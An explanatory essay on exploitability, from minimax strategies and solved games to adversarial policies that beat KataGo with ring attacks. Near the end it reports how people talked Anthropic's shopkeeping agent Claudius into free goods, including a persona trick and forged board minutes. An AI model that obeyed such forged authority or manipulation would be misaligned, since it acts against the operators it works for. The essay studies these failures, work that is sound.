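Suppose the winner of each round of rock-paper-scissors takes one point from the loser, and ties score nothing. A program plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, so they gain 0.25 points a round on average.

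| Opponent always plays | Average gain against ½ rock, ¼ paper, ¼ scissors | Average gain against ⅓ each |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.25 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.25 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a particular opponent. The best response to the first program is to play paper every time. This would be a bad strategy in general, because anyone who noticed it could play scissors.

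If a program plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, an opponent's rock earns $s-p$ on average, paper earns $r-s$ and scissors earns $p-r$. These add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent can profit. They are all zero only when each probability is a third. A program that plays this way breaks even on average against everyone, including people who have read its code.

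Shannon's chess machine picks the move whose worst case is best. A minimax strategy applies the same idea to a whole way of playing, including any use of chance. Let $u(x,y)$ be the program's average winnings when it uses strategy $x$ and its opponent uses $y$. The value of the game, $v$, is the most that the program can guarantee itself, and the exploitability of $x$ is how far its worst case falls below that:

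$$v = \max_x \min_y u(x,y), \qquad E(x) = v - \min_y u(x,y)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is 0. The first program's worst case is −0.25, so its exploitability is 0.25. The second program's exploitability is 0.

The second program gains no advantage from a bad opponent, though. Against someone who plays rock every time, it wins only as often as it loses, on average. It could win more by playing paper more often, but then a different opponent could exploit it.

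### Why the draw has to stay secret

A program that repeats rock, paper, scissors in that order also plays each option a third of the time, but it would lose every round to anyone who noticed the pattern. The guarantee holds only if the opponent chooses a move without knowing anything about the result of that round's random draw.

UC San Diego's *Linear Programming Notes IX* describes a version of matching pennies that the lecturer plays with his son. Each puts down a coin, and the father wins if both show the same side. If they chose at the same time, either could break even by tossing his coin. But the son looks at his father's coin before choosing, so the father always loses, even if he tosses his coin.

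If a program generates its random numbers from a seed, an opponent who has the program and the seed can generate the same numbers and, like the son, know every move in advance. So the programmer can safely publish the code and the probabilities, but not the seed.

### Checkers

In games like checkers, players take turns and can see the whole board, so a program doesn't need to hide its next move. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer, Neil Burch and colleagues announced a program that never loses from the normal starting position, whichever side it plays. Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

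The game has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions, too many to check one by one. The team worked backward from the end of the game to calculate whether each of the 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces was a win, a loss or a draw. They then searched forward from the start until the lines of play reached those positions. To prove that a player can draw, a search has to consider every move by the opponent but needs only one good reply to each, so it can skip most positions. The work began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak.

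A calculation that long could contain errors. Jonathan Schaeffer's team checked its results for consistency, and others independently verified some parts. The team also points out that a single wrong position deep in the search would be very unlikely to change the overall result.

Marion Tinsley, the greatest checkers player on record, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Even he could at best have drawn against this program. But the proof doesn't necessarily show how to win after an opponent makes a losing mistake. A strategy can be safe without taking full advantage of bad play, as in rock-paper-scissors.

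### Limit poker

Poker is harder for its size because the players can't see each other's cards. A program that bet only on strong hands would reveal them, so it has to bluff sometimes, and a minimax strategy specifies how often. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017; extended from their 2015 article in *Science*) describes Cepheus, a program that comes extremely close to such a strategy. It plays a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, a limit on raises, and about $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ decision points.

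Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is the average amount a perfect opponent who knew its whole strategy would win. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. If it were $10, that opponent would win about one cent a hand on average.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play isn't enough to reliably distinguish Cepheus's strategy from an exact solution. They imagine someone who plays the best response without error, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, which is about 61 million hands. This person would expect to finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but luck over that many hands has a standard deviation of about 39,000, so Cepheus would still come out ahead in roughly one such lifetime in 16.

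Earlier programs show that playing well is very different from being hard to exploit. The figures below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Average loss to Cepheus | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235.3 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 0.986 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, although a best response would have won more than ten times as much from it as Cepheus did. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus but was nearly twice as exploitable. Ordinary matches don't reveal such weaknesses unless an opponent knows how to exploit them.

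The team also put Cepheus online, where visitors could inspect its strategy and play against it. Cepheus won 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand over about 3.6 million hands. Most visitors didn't finish one match of 100 hands, so that average is weak evidence of how strong players would do. Among people who had played at least 500 hands, the best fifth still lost 87 thousandths per hand. Professionals often aim to win about 50 thousandths per hand from weaker players.

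### A public method and a secret key

Designers of secret codes have long assumed that the enemy will learn their method. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs stated the principle that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", and compared it to the assumption in game theory that the opponent finds out your strategy.

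Suppose a general has to send either 1 for "attack" or 0 for "wait". The general and the recipient toss a coin beforehand and keep the result secret. If it was heads, the general sends the opposite digit. An enemy who knows this method and intercepts a 1 learns nothing about the order, because the coin was fair and "attack with tails" and "wait with heads" both produce a 1. The result of the toss is the key, and it protects the message much as the hidden draw protects the rock-paper-scissors program.

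If the general uses the same toss for two messages, the enemy can tell whether the messages were the same. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, which is often impractical. Having many keys isn't enough by itself. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ possible keys, but about 30 letters of the coded text are normally enough to determine an ordinary English message.

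Most everyday encryption uses short keys and relies on the enemy not having enough computing power to break it. Nobody has proved that these codes can't be broken faster, so this protection is less certain than the general's coin.

Both kinds of security also protect only against the threat the designer specified. The coin doesn't hide that the general sent a message or stop a spy from stealing the key.

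### What a guarantee needs

The strategy must also cover everything the opponent is allowed to do. This is difficult in no-limit poker, where players can bet any number of their chips. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested a program that had prepared only for folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. An opponent limited to the same actions could win at most 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it. When the opponent could use other bet sizes, the program treated each one as the most similar bet it had prepared for. It then lost 2,403 thousandths per hand, more than three times the 750 it would have lost by folding every hand.

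Leading competition programs of the time also grouped similar hands together. Lisý and Bowling tested four of them and found that each could lose more than 3,180 per hand, although the top three in the 2016 competition had finished within 24 of one another.

An unbeatable program also requires enough computing power to find the strategy. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that games like chess have a best strategy for each side. But chess has somewhere between $10^{40}$ and $10^{50}$ positions, and nobody has yet found its best strategy.

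### Why self-play usually isn't enough

Self-play seems likely to remove a program's weaknesses, since each copy can win by exploiting the other's mistakes. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an idealised form of self-play is guaranteed to do so.

Imagine two copies that each answer the other's last move in rock-paper-scissors. Both play rock, then both play paper, then both play scissors, and so on. At every moment they are completely predictable, but their average over a full cycle is a third of each. The proof depends on averages like this one. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the two players' average strategies over many rounds, and let $\bar{u}$ be the first player's average winnings. Suppose that neither player would have done better by more than $\varepsilon$ a round if they had used any single strategy throughout. Then

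$$v \le \max_x u(x,\bar{y}) \le \bar{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \min_y u(\bar{x},y) \ge \bar{u} - \varepsilon$$

Subtracting the second bound from the first gives $E(\bar{x}) \le 2\varepsilon$. As the amount by which the players could have done better shrinks to zero, so does the exploitability of the average strategy.

Real systems often don't meet these conditions. They usually keep the latest version instead of the average, and their networks only approximate the best answer in the situations they encounter. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) reports self-play in a small game where one side hides a goal from the other. The best strategy was to choose the hiding place partly at random, but the players kept cycling through strategies and were nearly predictable for most of the training.

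Cepheus also learned by playing against itself, and Bowling and colleagues kept its final strategy because the average of its strategies during training turned out to be more exploitable. They could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win against it, so they didn't have to rely on the training alone. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that nobody can do this calculation for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible states. The best Go programs therefore had no guarantee against being exploited, however well they played.

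### More players and open-ended situations

With more players, even the idealised guarantee no longer holds. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives an example with three players, here called Ann, Bob and Carl. Ann can relax or defend, while Bob and Carl can each attack either Ann or the other. Anyone who attacks Ann while she relaxes takes a point from her. If Bob attacks Carl while Carl is attacking Ann, Bob takes a point from Carl, and the same holds with their roles reversed. If Bob and Carl attack each other, their attacks cancel out.

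Suppose Ann relaxes while Bob and Carl attack each other. Everyone scores zero, and nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. For example, if Bob attacked Ann instead, he would take a point from her but lose one to Carl. This is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is always a minimax strategy, so it guarantees a player at least the equilibrium score whatever the opponent does. With three players, Ann has no such guarantee, and she loses two points if Bob and Carl both attack her. Defending would have prevented the loss, but she had nothing to gain from it while they were attacking each other.

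Any player can still look for the strategy with the best worst case. But the worst case now includes all the other players joining forces against them, so even that strategy may guarantee very little.

A different problem arises when players share interests. Two oncoming drivers pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. A program that learned to keep left by training with copies of itself would do badly when it met one that had learned to keep right, although neither strategy is bad. MacQueen and Wright cite a program for the negotiation game Diplomacy that did well against copies of itself but poorly against opponents that played more like people.

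A program can win without a guarantee. Programs based on self-play have beaten professionals at poker with several players. MacQueen and Wright suggest that this may be because the part of the game these programs learn to play behaves much like a collection of two-player games, and they prove a limited guarantee for games close enough to this structure. But *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that no general proof yet shows that this kind of self-play reaches an equilibrium with more than two players.

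Outside games, there is often no complete list of actions and no agreed score. A chatbot's users can type anything, and they may want its help, its secrets or amusement. Nobody can calculate a best response to the chatbot without first deciding what counts as winning and what an opponent can do. Even Cepheus's guarantee covers only legal play, so it wouldn't protect the program from an opponent who had found a way to see its cards.

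## How did amateurs beat Go programs stronger than any professional?

Nobody can calculate how well a perfect opponent would do against a Go program, so the only way to learn whether it has a serious weakness is to look for one. Lee Sedol found one in AlphaGo during the fourth game of their 2016 match. At move 78, he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's near the centre, and AlphaGo's next few replies were poor. It resigned about a hundred moves later. Later analysis suggests that the move would have failed against the best reply. Lee lost the fifth game, so he had not found an exploit he could repeat.

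In 2022, Wang and colleagues used a computer to find a repeatable way to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, learns from self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues estimated that it plays better than any human once it searches more than about 128 positions per move, and people often let it search thousands.

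### Training against a frozen copy

An adversarial policy is a strategy that only has to beat one particular opponent. To make one, the team froze a copy of KataGo so that its weights never changed, then had a new network play against it repeatedly. The new network learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

The attacking program also searched possible continuations before each move. In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which works because the opponent is a copy. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's network for KataGo's turns. The team therefore needed to feed any board position into that network and read the output, but they didn't need to see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. During games, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

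The new network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to the full program. The team therefore first trained it against old, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever the network was winning more than half its games.

### Passing too soon

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

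The team's first successful attacker secured one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, leaving KataGo far ahead. But under the computer rules for these games, most such stones stay on the board, and an empty area that touches both colours scores for nobody. KataGo got nothing for much of its area, so the attacker's corner was enough to win. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching, and training the attacker took only 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

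Critics suspected that KataGo passed early because it had learned, or was set, to play the way people do, which would mean the attacker had won on a scoring technicality. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off the settings for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained under these scoring rules more than any others. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of a sample of 250 games. After its last move, its network typically predicted a win by about 134 points, although it was one move away from losing by an average of 86.

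The team was right that KataGo lost under the rules it was using, but the critics had good reason to be unimpressed. The forecasts look like what a person would expect from human scoring, so the attack showed little about KataGo's skill in the rest of the game. The attack also stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions per move, far fewer than people normally have it search.

The team patched KataGo with a hand-written rule that forbade it to pass while it still had moves outside its own safe territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. But another attacker learned to exploit the rule by setting up positions where KataGo should pass, because whichever player moves first in a certain area loses their stones.

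### The ring

Repeating the training against the patched program produced a much stronger attack, which also worked against the unpatched KataGo. These are its results against the unpatched version.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 41 of 50 |
| 10 million | 36 of 50 |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. But KataGo needs over an hour per move to search 10 million positions on a good home computer, so that much search is not a practical defence. The attacker searched only 600 positions per move.

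Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later gave a figure of 10%, based on a higher estimate for KataGo. The attacker played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

In one typical game, the attacker played White and opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the attacker built a small group that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded it with black stones that joined into a ring. Starting at move 74, the attacker spent more than 100 moves enclosing this ring from the outside. KataGo could easily have saved the ring until move 189, and the team thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the right move. After that, KataGo lost the ring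 and the game. In games like this, KataGo's network typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before it.

Wu suspects that KataGo miscounts the liberties of a ring. Its network works out the state of a group by combining information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. Along a line of connected stones, the information stops at the far end, but in a ring it can travel back to where it started, and the network may then count the same liberties again. A ring with four liberties left could look very safe, as if it had eight or twelve.

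The team found some support for this. They made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same in both. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, and the difference was concentrated in a few parts of one layer of the network. This shows that the complete ring causes the misjudgement, but not that it does so through double counting.

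Searching further helps in some of these positions. The team took ten that KataGo had misplayed while searching 1,600 positions per move and let it search 500,000, and it found a winning move in eight. But when they took five positions from games it had lost while searching a million and let it search a billion, it still chose a losing move in all five.

### People copy the machine

The attacker is a terrible Go player. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and he beat the earlier passing attacker by more than 250. On KGS, a Go website, the ring attacker played over 2,300 games against the public and ended up with a beginner's rank. Its search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of a person's, which put it at some disadvantage, but probably not enough to explain such a low rank.

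Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied records of its games and learned to do the same thing without a computer's help:

1. Build a small group and let the program surround it, so that its stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from the outside.
3. Make sure of the capture before the program defends.

He also had to hold enough of the board elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, then the strongest program available to play on KGS. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program was so far ahead that it won anyway. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

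The method also worked on other programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero while it searched 100,000 positions per move, and other people used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Without retraining, the attacking program won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It chose moves by simulating KataGo's replies, but these programs often replied differently. Pelrine had learned a general plan that he could adapt to his opponent's moves, and he did not need a copy of the opposing program or access to its network to use it.

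A machine search found the flaw, although people often tell the story as a triumph of human ingenuity. Professionals and amateurs had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it this way. Rings are rare in normal play, and the team didn't know about the weakness until their attacking program started winning with it. They also tried simple strategies a person might think of, such as mirroring KataGo's moves or playing around the edge of the board, but none worked well once KataGo searched even four positions per move. People designed the search and afterwards understood what it had found well enough to use it themselves, but there is no sign that they would have found it soon by playing.

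### Three attempts at a repair

A novice can learn to defend a ring in a few minutes, so a strong program seemed likely to be able to learn it too. Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to protect a program and trained new attackers against each.

Wu had already started on the simplest. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from positions with rings on the board, many of which he had chosen or adjusted by hand. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker won none of its 400 games against a version from May 2023 that searched 1,600 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move.

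Later versions of KataGo had much more of this training, but new attackers still beat them. One attacker, which didn't use a ring, set up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then needed to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade that capture, so one of the attacker's dead groups came back to life. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

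Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it learned to win, then trained the attacker to beat the new version. The final KataGo beat every earlier attacker nearly all the time, but not the last one. They also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using 5% as much compute as the defended program's training took. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096. So the repeated rounds gave some protection, at least against attackers trained with little compute. They also seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the undefended KataGo from 2022 won 66% of its games against the final version.

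The remaining possible explanation was the network's design. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use, or probably use, convolutional networks, which work from small neighbouring areas. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly. It reached about the level of top human players, but it also lost to rings. Even the original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the new program when that program searched 512 positions per move.

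The table shows the strongest ring attacks on each defence. It also gives the computing used for each attacker, including the earlier versions it was built from, as a share of the computing used for the program it beat.

| Defence | Attacker's wins at 4,096 positions per move | Attacker's wins at 65,536 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
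| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer had only about a fortieth of the original KataGo's training. Adapting the existing attacker to the transformer took less computing than training the transformer itself.

Defending against any one known attack was easy, but KataGo's training didn't carry over from one kind of ring to the next. People can treat a long ring and a short one, or a ring with a slightly different group inside, as much the same problem. The network had to learn many of these variations separately, and there are a great many of them.

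Tseng and colleagues now think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, perhaps because copies of a program rarely build or attack rings. That seems plausible, and the transformer result shows convolutional networks aren't the whole explanation. But all the programs they attacked had learned by self-play, so they couldn't compare self-play with other training methods. They also acknowledge that a larger transformer might do better. Training against many more attacks might work too, but in the nine rounds, making the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

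### Do current programs still fail?

No published test of this kind seems to cover a version of KataGo newer than May 2024. KataGo has kept training since then, so it may have become harder to beat with a ring, but nobody has shown that it's safe.

A well-publicised human win in July 2026 doesn't answer the question. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), but he had a two-stone handicap. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts that handicap at roughly 18 points. Shin lost the first game after a mistake in one corner, then won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones.

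Nothing in the press accounts suggests that Shin used a ring. In his first win, he followed a standard sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, and later cut one of KataGo's large groups in two. In the deciding game, he avoided complicated fights and built solid territory. He had studied KataGo for months beforehand, and thought its weakness was that it is "too perfect" and doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. If he is right, this is a flaw in handicap games, because a player who starts far behind needs the opponent to make mistakes, and the moves most likely to cause them aren't always the soundest ones. Still, Shin had to play extremely well to keep his lead, so his victory looks more like outplaying KataGo from a head start than outwitting it. He said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently even with two stones. International Business Times Australia's *World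 No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that before the match he had called winning an even game "currently impossible".

### Are these programs superhuman?

After Pelrine's wins, some people argued that there were probably no superhuman Go programs, since strong human players could beat the best programs. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. still use the word "superhuman".

They have good evidence for it in ordinary play. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo is stronger still. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating at about 4,500 when it searches 512 positions per move, more than 600 points above the best human at the time. These are Elo ratings, in which a player rated $R_A$ should on average score

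$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

per game against a player rated $R_B$. A lead of 600 points means winning about 97% of the time.

But this system gives each player a single number, which works only if beating a strong player is a sign of being strong. The ring attacker also won about 97% of its games against KataGo, so by the same formula its rating should be above 5,100. But KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so no set of ratings can place every player above the one it beats.

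Pelrine's contest was arguably unfair to the program, because he had studied a method for beating it, while the program couldn't learn from its losses. Retraining did let KataGo beat the original attacker. But Pelrine could also carry out several of the newer attacks on the defended programs, so retraining hasn't yet been enough to protect them.

Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call human robustness. Suppose an all-knowing observer could pause a program's game at any point and let a person of ordinary skill choose a few moves, without telling them what would happen next. If that person could reliably turn a loss into a win, the program isn't human-robust. None of the programs they tested met this standard, because an amateur could have saved the rings.

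The dispute is mostly about whether "superhuman" describes how well a program usually plays or how badly it can fail. KataGo is superhuman if judged by its usual play, and Shin's win with a handicap doesn't change that. The versions that Wang and Tseng's teams tested were not superhuman if judged by their worst failures, although it took a million training games to discover this.

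## Do people outwit AI systems outside Go?

In chess, video games, surveillance and shopkeeping, people have mostly looked for weaknesses by trying things and repeating whatever worked, without a computer search like the one that beat KataGo. They have often succeeded, but some of the systems they beat weren't very good at the job, and people can beat a weak opponent without any special trick.

### Blocked positions in chess

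For decades, the strongest chess programs followed Shannon's design, a limited search combined with a hand-written scoring formula. If a program looks ten moves ahead, a plan that pays off after fifteen doesn't affect its choice unless the formula rewards the early steps. Programmers call this the horizon effect. Short traps almost never worked against these programs, because the search found them. Players instead aimed for closed positions, in which the pawns block each other and little happens for a long time.

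Even world champions struggled to exploit the weaknesses of chess programs. In 1997 Garry Kasparov chose unusual openings against IBM's Deep Blue so that it couldn't rely on its stored openings, but the plan backfired and he lost the match. Vladimir Kramnik won two games against Deep Fritz in 2002 with slow, cautious play, then lost two and drew the match 4–4.

The best-known success is Hikaru Nakamura's 2008 win over Rybka, then the top chess program, in an online game with three minutes per player. Nakamura let Rybka advance its pawns and gain space until the position was completely blocked. He then twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece, which put Rybka 4 points ahead on Shannon's scale of piece values. But rooks need open lines, and the blocked position had none.

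A chess player can claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A draw scores 0, so a program whose formula puts it 4 points ahead will choose a pawn move that seems to cut its lead to 3 over a draw, even if the move ruins its position too far ahead for its search to detect. As the limit approached, Rybka pushed a pawn. Nakamura eventually broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, and gave checkmate after 271 moves. The clock also helped him, since Rybka had only two-thirds of a second per move on average.

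Nobody seems to have counted how many attempts it took to develop this method. Copeland remembers watching masters play many such games online, in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. They first learned to draw by closing the position, then found ways to win by trial and error, while the program repeated the strategic mistakes of earlier games. Mackenzie describes the same behaviour in a blocked game of his own, in *More on computers and humans*. His computer opponent shuffled its pieces for 49 moves, pushed a pawn, shuffled for 48 more and pushed another.

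Programmers have since built much stronger engines that search more deeply. Many also use learned scoring functions, which tend to judge long-term plans better than the old formulas did. By 2014 even a grandmaster with Rybka's help could lose to a newer program. Naroditsky, in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, had expected to make up for the engine's faster calculation by analysing the position on his own computer. By move 15 he began to see that he was wrong, and he lost to Stockfish 5. That was only one game, but today almost anyone can run a program far stronger than the world champion, and chess sites work hard to catch people who secretly use one. Closing the position no longer seems a practical way to beat the leading engines in an even game, though this doesn't prove that they have no blind spots left.

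People also tried changing the game. Arimaa, a chess-like game inspired by Kasparov's defeat, lets a player take up to four steps in a turn, which makes searching ahead much harder. The best human players kept beating the programs until 2015, when they lost to one by David Wu, who later wrote KataGo.

### 42 losses at Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five, each seeing only part of the map, fight to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five consisted of five neural networks that had learned the game by self-play. In August 2018 it won the first two games of a match against a team of very strong players, four of whom had played professionally. The people won the third game after the audience deliberately picked unhelpful heroes, the characters a team controls, for Five (OpenAI, 2018). A badly chosen team is weaker however it is played, so we can't tell from this loss whether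 the networks were also unprepared for that combination of heroes.

In April 2019 a later version of OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, in two straight games. OpenAI then invited the public to play against it. The company knew that clever strategies could exploit an earlier bot for one-on-one games, and wanted to find out whether the same was true of Five.

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that the bot, OpenAI Five, lost only 42 competitive games, a win rate of 99.4%. Packt notes that the wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those games, the rate is still 99.0%, and many of the people who quit were presumably losing.

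One team accounted for ten of the 42 wins, which luck can't explain. At the average rate of one human win in about 173 games, a team would need some 1,700 games to expect ten wins, but the event was open for only about 78 hours, long enough for roughly 100 games in a row. The team was either exceptionally strong or had found something that worked repeatedly, but it isn't clear which.

There is more evidence that the other winners simply played well. GamesBeat reports that only 115 people were on a winning team, and that 63% of them held the game's highest rank. The first team to win, a group of Thai professionals called Alpha Red, took 45 minutes. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* mentions allegations that human players cheated.

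*Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords* quotes OpenAI's claim that nobody found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect hand-written game bots. That may be right, but the public didn't search for very long. People played OpenAI Five in less than 1% as many competitive games as the million that the KataGo attacker played in training, and the total time Five spent playing against people equalled about 12 minutes of its own training. OpenAI also closed the event after three days, so outsiders couldn't test whether the method used by the team that won ten games would still have worked after Five was retrained.

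### Somersaults and a cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon analyst, describes a test of a system for detecting people in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), his book about military AI. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing the system to help small units notice what was around them, and engineers spent six days training it with a group of Marines. According to Business Insider, the engineers' robot then stood in the middle of a traffic circle while eight Marines tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected. Two did somersaults for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, and another walked along behind branches from a fir tree.

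These tricks apparently worked at the first attempt. The system had learned what people look like when they walk, and a somersaulting Marine or a moving box doesn't look like that. A human guard has probably never seen anyone somersault for 300 metres either, but would surely notice. Engineers could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the next group of Marines might have crawled under a blanket. KataGo's developers had much the same problem, because training the program against one kind of ring didn't protect it from the next.

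The story is less well sourced than its popularity suggests. The press versions seem to go back to a single passage in Scharre's book, which a journalist at *The Economist* posted on Twitter. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* points out that the passage relies on one man, whom it calls only Phil. The details also differ a little between accounts. For example, WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) gives a week of training and 300 yards. None of these accounts reports how reliably the system detected people who walked normally, or whether anyone fixed it. The story is a believable illustration of such failures, but it can't show how common they are.

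### A shop that gave things away

In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Staff called the shopkeeper Claudius. Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, handled the equipment and restocking. The model's weights stayed fixed, but it could keep notes, search the web, set prices and chat with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees.

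Staff immediately started trying to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items, but they easily talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It also made mistakes without being persuaded. It set prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, turned down $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When an employee asked why it gave a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes. It was offering them again within days, and the shop ended up losing money.

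Anthropic published the second part of *Project Vend* in December 2025. It had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and given Claudius better tools, including a record of customers and orders, a display of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before quoting them.

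A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, so not all of the improvement came from the shop becoming harder to cheat. Later, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted on the chief executive's name, and Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had won the job.

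A harder test came in November, when Anthropic set up a machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. Joanna Stern reported, in an article republished by To Vima, that nearly 70 journalists had access to the older version. It was strict at first, but one reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a day of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule and got it to stop charging altogether. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave both away, by which time it was more than $1,000 in the red.

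The newer version, with its chief executive, took over after a week and at first rejected such requests. Then the first reporter produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. Both agents accepted this, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the conversation may have grown so long that the model lost track of its goals. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use. People have also repeatedly got around the safeguards that companies build into language models.

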